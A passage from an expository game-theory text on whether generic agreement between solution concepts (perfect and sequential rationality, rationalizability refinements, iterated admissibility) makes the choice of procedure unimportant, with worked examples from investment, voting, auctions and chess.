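The set of perfectly rational states is semi-algebraic, however. Luo and colleagues adapt Blume and Zame's argument by contradiction:

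1. Suppose the closures differ for a full-dimensional set of payoffs. Then there is an open region of payoffs u, and a fixed distance d, such that above each u lies a point of the closure at least d away from every state with exactly those payoffs.
2. Choose one such point above each u. Because everything is semi-algebraic, we can make the choice with a semi-algebraic function, and every such function is continuous on some smaller open region.
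3. Take a u in the smaller region. The chosen point above it belongs to the closure, so some sequence of states converges to it, with payoffs u′, u″ and so on that approach u.
4. By continuity, the chosen points above u′, u″ and so on converge to the same place. Far enough along the sequence, the chosen point is closer than d to a state with the same payoffs, which contradicts step 1.

Qian's version is easier to picture. Outside a lower-dimensional set, the space of payoffs divides into finitely many open regions, and within each region the states above different payoffs form sets of the same shape that vary continuously. So if states at neighbouring payoffs in a region converge to a limit there, states at the limit's own payoff also converge to it. In the one-variable game, the shape changes only at u = 1, so the regions are u < 1, where there are no states for r, and u > 1, where the states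 form an interval above each u.

### From equilibrium to rationalizability

Because Luo and colleagues work with one player's choice problem, they find a single lower-dimensional set of exceptional payoffs for each player. Outside it, the perfectly rational and the sequentially rational strategies coincide, whatever set of opposing strategies the player considers possible. Because the exceptional payoffs don't depend on which opposing strategies the player considers possible, the result extends to any concept that combines such choice problems, whether or not it assumes equilibrium.

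A set of strategies is sequentially rationalizable if each strategy in it is sequentially rational for a player who expects the others to choose from the set. Perfect rationalizability replaces sequential rationality with perfect rationality. By the theorem, the two concepts leave the same strategies for almost all payoffs on any tree. In the one-variable game, both eliminate r when u < 1, but at u = 1 only perfect rationalizability does. Luo and colleagues didn't extend the theorem to extensive-form rationalizability, which restricts the beliefs a player may adopt after a surprise, and left that for further research.

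### Where mistakes matter on a whole region

The theorem requires both concepts to use the same theory of mistakes. In equilibrium all players share one theory, but under rationalizability each player may have a different one. Luo and colleagues give a three-player game in which player 1 can exit, which is strictly better than either of two other moves. Player 2's plan is optimal only if one of those two mistakes has a probability of at most 1/3, and player 3's only if that same probability is at least 2/3. Both plans can therefore be optimal only if players 2 and 3 have different theories. The two concepts disagree in this game and for all nearby payoffs. The game also separates sequential equilibrium from perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a weaker concept that doesn't derive players' beliefs from a common set of mistakes.

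In the one-variable game with u above 1, player 2 is willing to choose r only if q ≤ 1 − 1/u. Player 2 must believe that R accounts for at least 99% of player 1's mistakes when u = 1.01, 50% when u = 2, and 1% when u = 100. Perfect equilibrium allows r in all three cases because it permits any ratio between the mistakes. Proper equilibrium requires the share of R, the worse mistake, to shrink to zero, so it rules out r for every finite u.

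All these statements hold for a fixed tree. Pimienta and Shen (2014) warn that combining two successive moves of one player into a single move can turn a generic game into a non-generic one, or the reverse. Even where the outcomes don't change, the equilibrium strategies may. In Battle of the Sexes with the outside option, suppose that player 1 chooses between Out, U and D in one step, instead of going in first and then choosing U or D. The five end points and their payoffs stay the same, but player 1 no longer makes a separate choice between U and D, so sequential equilibrium doesn't require that choice to be optimal. Player 2 can then believe that U is twice as likely as D, which makes L and R equally good, and can play L with any probability up to 3/4 without giving player 1 a reason to go in. In the two-step tree, only the probabilities 0 and 1/3 support staying out.

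## Varying what players believe instead of what they are paid

The genericity results so far vary the payoffs and assume that they are common knowledge. We can instead keep the payoffs close to fixed values and vary what the players believe about them and about each other's beliefs. This gives another theorem about generic agreement, which covers every refinement of rationalizability at once but counts against the refinements.

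### An investment game

Two players each decide whether to invest. Investing pays w if the other player also invests and w − 1 if not. Not investing pays 0. With w = 0.4, the matrix is:

| | Invest | Don't |
|---|---|---|
| **Invest** | 0.4, 0.4 | −0.6, 0 |
| **Don't** | 0, −0.6 | 0, 0 |

A player who thinks the other will invest with probability p expects w − 1 + p from investing. At w = 0.4, investing is better if p is above 0.6. If w is common knowledge, both actions are rationalizable, and the game has one equilibrium where both players invest and one where neither does. The elimination procedures delete nothing, and this stays true if w changes a little.

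Two well-known refinements make opposite predictions. Pareto dominance selects the equilibrium that both players prefer, so it predicts investment. Risk dominance selects the action with the higher expected payoff if the other player is equally likely to invest or not. Investing then has an expected payoff of −0.1, so risk dominance predicts no investment.

### Types and closeness

A player who is unsure about w has a first-order belief, a probability distribution over the possible values of w. The player also has a second-order belief, about w and the other player's first-order belief, and so on for higher orders. The infinite list of these beliefs is the player's type. Common knowledge that w = 0.4 corresponds to the type of a player who is certain of this value, certain that the other player is certain of it, and so on.

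Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2007), in *Interim correlated rationalizability*, extended rationalizability to types. At the start, every type may choose any action. In each round, a type keeps an action if it is a best reply to some belief about the payoffs, the other player's type and the other player's action. This belief must match what the type already believes about the payoffs and the other player's type, and it must assign positive probability only to actions that the other player's type kept in the previous round.

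"Correlated" means that players may suspect a link between the other player's action and the payoffs, even if that player knows nothing about the payoffs. Suppose two states are equally likely and player 2 is indifferent between L and R. Player 1 can take a sure 0.6, or gamble and get 1 if player 2 chooses L in the first state or R in the second, and 0 otherwise. If player 2's choice is independent of the state, the gamble is worth 0.5. If player 1 believes that player 2 chooses L in the first state and R in the second, it is worth 1.

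Allowing such suspicions ensures that the answer depends only on the list of beliefs. If we ruled out these suspicions, the answer could change when we gave the players private signals that left their beliefs about the state unchanged at every order. Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris give an example of such signals, where the gamble is worth 2/3 even if player 2's choice depends only on player 2's signal.

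Two types are close in the product topology if their beliefs nearly agree up to some high order, even if their beliefs beyond that order differ completely. The idea is that an economist could learn at most finitely many orders of beliefs, and those only roughly.

### Two kinds of small doubt

Suppose each player sees w with a private error of at most 0.001. Beforehand, the players think w could lie anywhere in a wide range that extends below 0 and above 1, with no value much more likely than another.

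A player whose signal is below −0.001 knows that w is negative and doesn't invest. Suppose we have shown that nobody with a signal below some c < 1/2 invests. A player with signal c thinks the other's signal is as likely to be lower as higher, so the other invests with a probability of at most 1/2. The expected payoff from investing is then at most c − 1/2, which is negative, so this player doesn't invest either. We can keep raising c in this way until it reaches 1/2. The same argument, starting from signals above 1, shows that everyone with a signal above 1/2 invests.

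A player with signal 0.4 therefore doesn't invest, even though they are certain that w is at least 0.399. The other player's signal may be 0.398, and a player with that signal thinks the first player's may be 0.396. About 200 such steps lead to a signal at which nobody would invest. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme published this argument in 1993 and took it as support for risk dominance.

Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, use a variation by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin to show that the selection depends on the kind of noise. The players first see a public signal y, which is less precise than their private signals. All errors follow normal distributions, and they all shrink together, the private ones faster. In the limit, players invest if their private signal is above a cutoff x that solves

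x = Φ(√π (x − y)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If y is 0.5, the cutoff is 0.5. If y is 0.6, the cutoff is about 0.29, so a player with a private signal of 0.4 invests.

This player learns almost nothing new about w from the public signal, but it helps the player predict the other's signal. The player now puts the probability that the other's signal is above 0.4 at about 64%, more than the 60% needed to make investing worthwhile. As the errors vanish, beliefs under both kinds of noise come to agree with common knowledge of w = 0.4 at every order, but the two kinds of noise select opposite actions.

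### Any rationalizable action can become the only one

Weinstein and Yildiz prove a structure theorem for finite games that meet a richness condition, which requires each action to be strictly dominant for some possible payoffs. In the investment game, it is enough that w could be below 0 or above 1. Under this condition, if an action is rationalizable for a type from a model with finitely many types, there are types arbitrarily close to that type for which the action is the only rationalizable one.

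In the investment game, we can build such types one at a time. Ann is certain that w is 1.2, so she invests whatever the other player does. Bob is certain that w is 0.4 and that he is playing against Ann, so he expects 0.4 from investing and invests. Carol is certain that w is 0.4 and that she is playing against Bob, so she invests too. The hundredth person in this chain has beliefs that match common knowledge of w = 0.4 through 99 orders, and investing is that person's only rationalizable action. If Ann is instead certain that w is −0.4, nobody in the chain invests.

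The general proof also builds types in layers, but it first breaks ties by giving the type a tiny probability of payoffs for which the chosen action is dominant. In Dekel and Fudenberg's work on small doubts, players knew their own payoffs, so one round of eliminating weakly dominated strategies was still justified. That round is no longer justified when players can doubt their own payoffs. In Asheim and Dufwenberg's matrix with rows U, M and D, a player who is certain that the opponent will play L, and who assigns even a tiny probability to D having a higher payoff than U, strictly prefers D. So even a weakly dominated strategy can be the only rationalizable one for a nearby type.

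Bob and Carol are badly mistaken about each other, and no common prior (a shared probability distribution from which all the players' beliefs follow) could produce their beliefs. But the theorem also holds if we allow only models with a common prior. Weinstein and Yildiz illustrate this with a version of Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game. The value of w is 0.4 or −0.4 with equal probability, and only player 1 learns which. If it is 0.4, player 1's computer sends a message to player 2's computer, which automatically confirms it. Player 1's computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1/2 probability of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does.

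If player 2 receives nothing, the probability that w is −0.4 is 2/3, so player 2 doesn't invest. If player 1 sent a message and got no reply, the probability that player 2 never received it is 2/3. Player 1 then expects player 2 to invest with a probability of at most 1/3, and doesn't invest either. Whenever a message goes unanswered, it is twice as likely that the message was lost as that the reply was, so neither player invests, even after 100 messages. If we replace −0.4 with 1.2, the odds stay the same but both players invest, because 2/3 is more than 0.6.

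These examples all involve coordination, but Yildiz (2004), in *Generic Uniqueness of Rationalizable Actions*, does the same for a game of pursuit. Acting pays w in the favorable case and w − 1 in the other, and not acting pays 0. Player 1 wants to act only if player 2 doesn't, while player 2 wants to act only if player 1 does. The possible values of w are evenly spaced, starting just below 0, and each player is almost certain that the other's signal is one step lower than their own. At the lowest signal, neither player acts. We can then work upward:

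| Steps above the lowest signal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 acts** | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| **Player 2 acts** | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

Each type has only one rationalizable action, but the pattern of actions repeats every four steps, however small the steps are. To use this prediction, an economist would have to know the players' signals to within less than one step.

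### Why generic agreement doesn't support a refinement

Yildiz also proved that, under the richness condition, the types with a single rationalizable action form an open and dense set in the product topology. The set is open because a sufficiently small change in beliefs can remove rationalizable actions but can't add any. It is dense because there are types from finite models arbitrarily close to every type and, by the structure theorem, types with a single rationalizable action arbitrarily close to each of those.

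All refinements agree on the open and dense set of types with only one rationalizable action, since there is only one action to select. The choice between Pareto dominance and risk dominance still matters. The two disagree when w = 0.4 is common knowledge. They agree for nearby types with a single rationalizable action, but that action is investing for some of these types and not investing for others. An economist who knows only finitely many orders of the players' beliefs can't tell which of these types the players are.

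Weinstein and Yildiz count a prediction as robust if it still holds, under the same refinement, in every model whose beliefs are close enough to the original ones up to some finite order. They prove that the robust predictions of any equilibrium refinement are exactly those that hold for all rationalizable strategies. In the investment game, neither "both invest" nor "neither invests" is robust.

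Penta (2009), in *On the Structure of Rationalizability for Arbitrary Spaces of Uncertainty*, compares predicting players' actions to predicting a coin toss. The toss seems random only because our model leaves out the forces that determine how the coin lands. Similarly, a full description of the players' beliefs, which nobody has, would usually determine what they do.

### Assuming less than richness

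The richness condition can be hard to justify. In an auction, it requires that even a bid that makes no sense under the rules could be dominant, so the players can't be sure that everyone knows the rules. In a game tree, the condition fails automatically. In the entry game, for example, Fight can never be strictly dominant because it ties with Accommodate. Weinstein and Yildiz address this by adding small random errors to the players' moves.

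The published version, Penta (2013), replaces richness with a construction that applies to any set of possible payoffs. We start with the actions that are strictly dominant for some possible payoffs. We then add every action that is the only best reply, for some possible payoffs, to a belief about actions already on the list, and repeat until there are no more to add. The structure theorem holds for a rationalizable action if the action is on the list and a belief about listed actions justifies it.

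This can be enough to recover the full theorem. In one of Penta's examples, two people each propose 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1 unit of a public good, and they get the average of their proposals. Both want the same ideal quantity, which is one of these five amounts, but they may not know which. Only the proposals 0 and 1 can be dominant. But if the ideal is 1/2 and the other person proposes 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise, the best proposal is p, so all five proposals get onto the list. When it is common knowledge that the ideal is 1/4, the obvious prediction is that both propose 1/4, but some nearby types must propose 0 and others must propose 1/2, even though everyone knows the rules and that they all want the same thing.

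In the investment game, if it is common knowledge that w is between 0.1 and 0.9, neither action can be dominant, so the list is empty. Both actions are then rationalizable for every type, because a type can justify investing by expecting the other player to invest, and not investing by expecting the opposite. If the range is instead 0.1 to 1.2, only investing is on the list. Investing is then the only rationalizable action for some types, but no type is limited to not investing. Small doubts can therefore overturn the prediction of risk dominance but not that of Pareto dominance.

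### Objections to the product topology

Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2006), in *Topologies on types*, object that the product topology ignores very high orders of belief, although these affect behavior. In the e-mail game where w may be −0.4, investing can be a best reply under common knowledge, but a player who has exchanged a million messages still loses at least 0.27 on average by investing. The loss doesn't shrink as the number of messages grows, even though the beliefs converge.

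In the strategic topology, types are close only if they behave similarly. Each action in a game has a smallest loss that players must be willing to accept for the action to be rationalizable. A sequence of types converges if these losses converge for every action in every game. When w = 0.4 is common knowledge, each action is better than the alternative by at least 0.4 if the other player does the same, so both actions are also rationalizable for all sufficiently close types. The types with a single rationalizable action are therefore not dense in this topology. *Uniform topologies on types* (2010) describes the strategic topology as imposing the minimum restrictions that make rationalizable behavior continuous. An economist who allows a larger set of perturbations will make some predictions that aren't robust.

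Another objection is that the perturbed models made the original payoffs too unlikely from the start. In the e-mail game, w had only an even chance of being 0.4. In the example with a public signal, if the private errors have a standard deviation of 0.001, a value of w near 0.4 is about ten standard deviations from a public signal of 0.6. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris count a model as close only if its prior gives the original payoffs a probability near one. By this standard, some nearby model selects not investing but none selects investing, which favors risk dominance.

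Weinstein and Yildiz accept this approach when there was an earlier stage with known probabilities. Suppose an economist considers common knowledge of w = 0.4 and the two e-mail games equally likely, and then learns that the players' knowledge of w extends through twenty orders. The probability that they are in either e-mail game is then about one in a million, and the economist can reasonably use a refinement to make a prediction. But Weinstein and Yildiz argue that in many situations there was no earlier stage, and the prior is only a way to describe the players' current beliefs.

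### Why "open and dense" doesn't mean "probability one"

The different definitions of "generic" agree for the payoffs of finite games, but the proof doesn't carry over to types, which are infinite lists of beliefs and have no standard notion of volume. Yildiz, writing alone and with Weinstein, warns against concluding that few types have several rationalizable actions.

The definitions of "generic" can differ greatly in how they classify the types in finite models. Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris prove that these types are dense in both topologies but that the set of all other types is residual. So under the residual definition, every model with finitely many types is an exception, including most models that economists use.

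The probability that a player's type has several rationalizable actions depends on how the players get their information. If w is uniform between 0 and 1 and publicly announced, both actions are rationalizable with probability one. If w is uniform between −1 and 2 and each player sees it with a small private error, each player has a single rationalizable action with probability one, because both actions are rationalizable only at a signal of exactly 1/2.

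## Does agreement for almost all payoffs make the choice of procedure unimportant?

Results about generic agreement can make the choice between procedures look like a matter of taste. The argument has three steps:

1. Two procedures give different predictions only on a null set of payoffs.
2. We can treat the payoffs of the games we meet as random draws from a distribution with a density, so the probability of meeting an exception is zero.
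3. So our predictions don't depend on which procedure we use.

Many authors rely on something like this, usually without stating it, when they restrict a theorem to generic games. For example, *Robust Equilibria in Generic Extensive form Games* (2024) calls such a restriction "a mild constraint" because the set of excluded payoffs has lower dimension than the whole payoff space.

The first step fails for some pairs of procedures on game trees, but it is a theorem for the four procedures on payoff matrices of a fixed size. If the second step were also right, weak dominance would almost never delete a strategy that strict dominance leaves in a matrix. Yet Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler observe that weak-dominance concepts give "sharp predictions in many games of applied interest". Many of those games must lie in the null set, usually because of their rules.

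### Ties that come from the rules

Voters usually care who wins an election, not who voted for whom. *On stable outcomes of approval, plurality, and negative plurality games* (De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and Pimienta, 2015) therefore describes a voting game by one number for how much each voter values each candidate's victory. With four voters and three candidates, that makes twelve numbers. Under approval voting, each voter approves as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. Each voter has eight possible ballots, so the payoff matrix has 4,096 cells and 16,384 payoffs. Because the twelve numbers determine all of these payoffs, elections of this kind are a null set among matrices of that size.

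Suppose all four voters like candidate a best, two of them rank b second, and the other two rank c second. Any ballot that leaves out a is weakly dominated, and so is any ballot that includes the voter's least favorite. After one round of weak elimination, a therefore gets four approvals and the others get at most two each. Strict dominance deletes nothing, because if the other three voters approve only c, then c wins whatever the fourth does, and every ballot is a best reply. Rationalizability therefore allows c to win, even though all four voters prefer a. The same holds for any utilities with these rankings, so the two predictions differ on a region of positive volume in the twelve-dimensional space of utilities.

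Communication creates ties too. In a cheap-talk game, an informed player sends a message and the receiver then chooses an action, but the message itself doesn't affect anyone's payoff. Sobel (2019) shows in *Iterated weak dominance and interval-dominance supermodular games* that weak dominance deletes more strategies in these games than strict dominance does. Under a monotonicity assumption, iterated weak dominance rules out the equilibrium in which messages carry no information whenever the game also has an informative equilibrium.

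Sometimes people create ties on purpose, choosing payoffs to make a particular procedure work, and such payoffs are nothing like a random draw. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so a bidder's own bid affects only whether they win. If bidders know what the object is worth to them, bidding that amount weakly dominates every other bid, but not strictly, because many bids lead to the same result. Heifetz and colleagues prove that, with at least three players, a planner who doesn't know the players' preferences can design a finite game in which comprehensive rationalizability leaves only the outcome the planner wants. The game includes the threat of fines, which can be as small as the planner likes and which nobody ends up paying.

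One reply is to apply genericity only to the numbers that can actually vary. De Sinopoli and his co-authors prove that, for generic utilities over candidates, negative plurality voting (where each voter votes against one candidate) has finitely many equilibrium outcomes, as an earlier paper by De Sinopoli does for ordinary plurality voting. They also show that if one order of deleting weakly dominated ballots leads to a single outcome, no other order can lead to a different one. For approval voting, they prove this only for outcomes in which at most three candidates have a chance of winning. *Regular Potential Games* (2017) takes the same approach to games in which a single function tracks what each player gains by switching strategies, and shows that almost all such games have only regular equilibria.

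Each of these results needs its own proof, because genericity over matrix cells doesn't imply genericity over outcomes. *On the Generic Finiteness of Equilibrium Outcome Distributions in Game Forms* (Govindan and McLennan, 2001) gives a three-player example with infinitely many equilibrium distributions, and Kukushkin, Litan and Marhuenda (2007) found an example with two players.

### Tied games in which procedures agree

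Another possible reply is that rules do create ties, but these ties cause little disagreement. Heifetz and colleagues support this with several games in which iterated admissibility and comprehensive rationalizability give the same answer. The two procedures differ in their three-by-three game, but only because of a coincidence that the rules of the other games don't produce.

In an example from Hervé Moulin, three voters, one of whom is the president, choose among a, b and c. An alternative with at least two votes wins, and if all three votes differ, the president's choice wins. The president prefers a to b and b to c. Voter 2 ranks them c, a, b, and voter 3 ranks them b, c, a.

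The president's vote matters only if the other two disagree, and then it decides the result, so voting for a weakly dominates the president's alternatives. The first round also deletes each other voter's vote for their least favorite, so voter 2 can still vote for a or c, and voter 3 for b or c. Now a wins unless voters 2 and 3 both choose c. Both prefer c to a, so voting for c weakly dominates their other option. The final prediction is that c wins, the worst result for the president.

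The Dekel–Fudenberg procedure stops after the first round, because voter 2's choice between a and c makes no difference if voter 3 votes for b. It therefore allows either a or c to win. Rationalizability deletes nothing, since a voter who is certain that the other two will vote the same way is indifferent among all three votes. These three predictions depend only on the rankings. If we draw all nine utilities independently from the same density, the rankings form such a cycle with probability 1/18.

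In another example, two people divide $10. Each names a whole number of dollars from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to at most 10, both get what they named. If they add up to more, the person who named less gets that amount and the other gets the rest, and equal numbers give $5 each. Naming 6 strictly dominates naming 4 or less. It only weakly dominates naming 5, because the two give the same payoff if the other person names 5 or 6. After the first round of weak elimination, 6 to 10 remain. From then on, 6 strictly dominates the highest remaining number, so 10, 9, 8 and 7 disappear in turn, and both players name 6 and get $5.

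Rationalizability deletes only 0 to 4. Against someone who names 5, every number from 5 to 10 gives $5, so they are all best replies.

In the third example, two firms compete on price. Each can produce a good at a cost of 2 per unit and must charge a whole-number price. Customers buy 10 − p units at price p, all from the cheaper firm, and split their purchases equally if the prices are the same. A firm with no competitor would earn the most by charging 6. The first round of weak elimination leaves prices 3 to 6. Later rounds remove 6, 5 and 4 in turn because undercutting is better, so both firms charge 3 and each earns 3.5. The Dekel–Fudenberg procedure gives the same prediction because a mixture with most of its weight on 5 and a little on 3 strictly dominates 6, and a similar mixture dominates 5. But rationalizability allows any price of 2 or more, because if the other firm charges 2, no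 price brings a profit and all of these prices are best replies.

Heifetz and colleagues also include a second-price auction in which each bidder has a private whole-number signal and the object is worth the highest signal to everyone. The first round deletes bids below a bidder's own signal, because the value can't be less than that signal. The second round deletes bids above it, because they win extra auctions only when someone else has bid more than the bidder's signal. The price in those cases is at least the value, since nobody bids below their signal. After two rounds, all bidders bid exactly their signals.

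Chess-like games also have many payoff ties. In a perfect-information game between two players with strictly opposed interests, iterated admissibility leaves a single result after at most n − 1 rounds, where n is the number of possible results. Christian Ewerhart proved this in 2002, after showing that two rounds are enough for chess, and Østerdal later gave a shorter proof.

In chess, if one side can force a win, the strategies that do so weakly dominate all others, and one round of elimination is enough. If neither side can force a win, both can force a draw. The first round then deletes strategies that could reach a winning position and fail to win. In the second round, any strategy that could let the opponent reach a winning position is weakly dominated, because it loses there when the player could have forced a draw, so only draws remain. Apt and Simon show that with more possible results,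 two rounds remove at least the best remaining result for each player, unless one player can already force theirs.

Even in these games, the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure can give a different answer. Suppose player 1 opens with A or B. After either move, player 2 can take a draw or gamble. If player 2 gambles, player 1 wins with the right reply and loses with the wrong one. The first round deletes player 1's plans to make the wrong reply. Gambling only after A is not strictly dominated, because it gives player 2 the same result as always taking the draw if player 1 opens with B. A win for player 1 therefore remains possible under the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure, whereas iterated admissibility predicts a draw.

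| Game | Rationalizability | Dekel–Fudenberg | Iterated admissibility and comprehensive rationalizability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote with a president | a, b or c wins | a or c wins | c wins |
| Dividing $10 | each names 5 to 10 | both name 6 | both name 6 |
| Price competition | each charges 2 or more | both charge 3 | both charge 3 |
| Opening with A or B | any result | draw, or player 1 wins | draw |

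So the reply works for the choice between iterated admissibility and comprehensive rationalizability in all four games, but rationalizability gives a less precise prediction than either in each game. A small change in the players' payoffs would not remove any of these differences.

### Payoffs in whole cents

Games with money payoffs raise a different problem for the idea of a random draw, because money comes in whole cents. The whole-cent games of a given size form a null set, since we can list them one by one. Two procedures could therefore in principle agree for almost all payoffs and disagree in every whole-cent game.

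With elimination procedures, every exception satisfies one of finitely many polynomial equations, so in games of a given size the exceptions become rare as the number of possible payoffs grows. If each payoff can take N values, an equation of degree d holds in at most a share d/N of the games, unless it holds for all payoffs. A tie is an equation of degree 1. If payoffs range from $0 to $100 in whole cents, there are 10,001 possible values, and about 0.04% of two-by-two games have a tie that affects a choice. For ten-by-ten games, the share is about 9%. Ties are much more common on a coarser scale. If payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to 10, as in many classroom examples and some experiments, 32% of two-by-two games have such a tie.

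### Near ties

Even if payoffs come from a density, so that exact ties have probability zero, near ties are common. Suppose the payoffs in a two-by-two game are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Each player compares two payoffs for each of the opponent's strategies, which makes four comparisons. The payoffs in each comparison differ by at least 0.01 with probability 0.99², so all four pairs do with probability 0.99⁸, or 92.3%. In the other 7.7% of games, at least one pair differs by less than 0.01.

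In larger games, there are more comparisons. The probability that n payoffs are all more than e apart is

(1 − (n − 1)e)ⁿ.

Suppose payoffs are drawn independently and uniformly from [0, 1]. The probability that n of them are all at least e apart is (1 − (n − 1)e)ⁿ. We can derive this by sorting the payoffs, then lowering the second smallest by e, the third smallest by 2e, and so on. This reversible step turns every list with gaps of at least e into a sorted list on an interval of length 1 − (n − 1)e. In a ten-by-ten game, the payoffs player 1 compares in one column are all at least 0.01 apart with probability 0.91¹⁰, or about 39%. Player 1 has ten such columns and player 2 has ten rows, so the probability that the whole game has no gap under 0.01 between payoffs a player compares is 0.39²⁰, or about six in a billion. Even a gap under 0.001 occurs in 84% of ten-by-ten games.

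Many of these gaps don't affect the prediction, but some do. Suppose a two-by-two game has one near tie, between player 1's payoffs in column L. Moving one of those payoffs just past the other changes player 1's preferred row against L. This changes the prediction of every procedure unless R strictly dominates L for player 2. In a random game, R strictly dominates L one time in four, so the prediction changes three times in four.

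If we know the payoffs exactly, a defender of the original argument can rightly say that the jump is a problem for all the procedures, since they still agree on each side of the tie. But an economist who rounds the payoffs may be analyzing a tied game when the true game is only close to a tie. A strictly dominated strategy stays strictly dominated after any small enough change in payoffs, so if the rounding errors are small enough, rationalizability keeps every strategy in the rounded game that it keeps in the true game. The cautious procedures don't have this property. In Asheim and Dufwenberg's matrix with rows U, M and D, iterated admissibility predicts (U, L), but if D's true payoff against L is 1.01 instead of 1, no strategy is dominated. Someone who works with rounded payoffs therefore has a reason to prefer rationalizability.

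Near ties also matter because real doubts are not infinitely small. Suppose that, in the same matrix, player 1's payoff from D against L and player 2's payoff from R against U are both reduced to 0.99. The relevant payoffs no longer coincide, and all four procedures predict (U, L). But if player 2 thinks that player 1 will choose U with probability 98% and D by mistake with probability 2%, then L gives player 2 an expected payoff of 0.98 and R gives about 0.99, so player 2 chooses R. Any probability of D above 1% has the same effect, whereas with an exact tie an arbitrarily small probability would have been enough.

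So what players believe about deleted strategies still matters near a tie, even though all the procedures agree there. Dekel and Fudenberg distinguish players who are almost certain that the payoffs are exactly as stated from players who are certain that the payoffs are almost as stated. They consider the first assumption more appropriate for modelling how players explain a surprising move. The rounding example is a case of the second.

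### The same prediction for different reasons

Equivalence theorems are useful for calculation, because if two procedures give the same answer, we can use whichever is easier. Pimienta and Shen's result lets us do that with perfect, quasi-perfect and sequential equilibrium in generic trees. But authors sometimes also cite an equivalence to support one procedure with the good reasons for another.

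Catonini and De Vito introduce iterated admissibility by citing Shimoji's finding that it often leads to the same outcome as extensive-form rationalizability when payoffs are generic. They describe the foundations of extensive-form rationalizability as "well understood" and those of iterated admissibility as elusive, and then provide their own for the latter. The equivalence is a good reason to take an interest in iterated admissibility, but it doesn't supply those foundations.

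The vote with a president shows why. Catonini and De Vito mention voting as an application of iterated admissibility. If the voters choose at the same time, they observe no moves to explain, so extensive-form rationalizability is just rationalizability, which allows any of the three alternatives to win. The idea that players explain each other's moves as rational for as long as they can therefore doesn't support the prediction that c wins, and only an argument about caution can. In Catonini and De Vito's other example, money burning, one player moves first and the other sees the move, so reasoning about observed moves can apply.

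Hillas and Samet (2014) doubt that the usual common-knowledge argument justifies iterated weak dominance. A strategy that is weakly dominated given what players know early in the process may not be weakly dominated given what they know at the end. In Asheim and Dufwenberg's matrix, the procedure deletes D because U gives a higher payoff against R, and later deletes R. Once player 1 knows that player 2 will choose L, U and D both give 1, so player 1 no longer has a reason to reject D.

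The objection applies only to matrices in the null set, because every deletion outside it is strict. But that set includes games with tied payoffs, such as elections, where economists most need weak dominance. Agreement for almost all payoffs therefore doesn't resolve the objection for those games.

### Checking one game at a time

When using genericity results, it is better to replace the word "generic" with the condition that the proof needs, and then check whether a particular game satisfies it. *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (2026) states such a condition for two-player matrices. It is the familiar limit on how many pure best replies a mixed strategy can have, extended to every smaller matrix we get by deleting strategies. The paper then adds that the condition holds for almost all pairs of payoff matrices and, as a separate claim, for almost all zero-sum games.

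To check whether the four procedures agree on a particular matrix, it is enough to run iterated admissibility and calculate v, the best guarantee against a strategy, for each strategy in each round. Each v is the solution to a linear program, which a computer can find quickly. If no v is zero, all four procedures give the same answer for this matrix, however the payoffs arose. The calculation is more informative than knowing that the matrix is generic, because it also shows how accurate the payoffs need to be. The prediction stays the same if every payoff error is less than half the smallest absolute value of v. In the altered Asheim–Dufwenberg matrix, that smallest value is 0.01, so errors below 0.005 can't change the prediction.

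The vote with a president, the division of $10 and the pricing game all have to fail this test, and do so in the first round, because rationalizability gives a different answer in each. But they satisfy the weaker condition of Heifetz and colleagues, that each surviving strategy is the only best reply to some full-support belief about the previous round's strategies. Iterated admissibility and comprehensive rationalizability therefore agree in all three. In the division of $10, naming 8 is the only best reply to 9, and it remains so when the belief also gives a little probability to the other possible numbers.

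The order of deletion doesn't matter in games that satisfy the Marx–Swinkels condition. The vote satisfies it, as does any vote with strict rankings. The division of $10 also satisfies it, because whenever one person gets the same amount from two numbers, so does the other. The pricing game doesn't. If the other firm charges 3, a firm makes no profit at a price of either 2 or 4, but the other firm earns nothing in the first case and 7 in the second. The order may still not matter in the pricing game, but we can't use this condition to show that.
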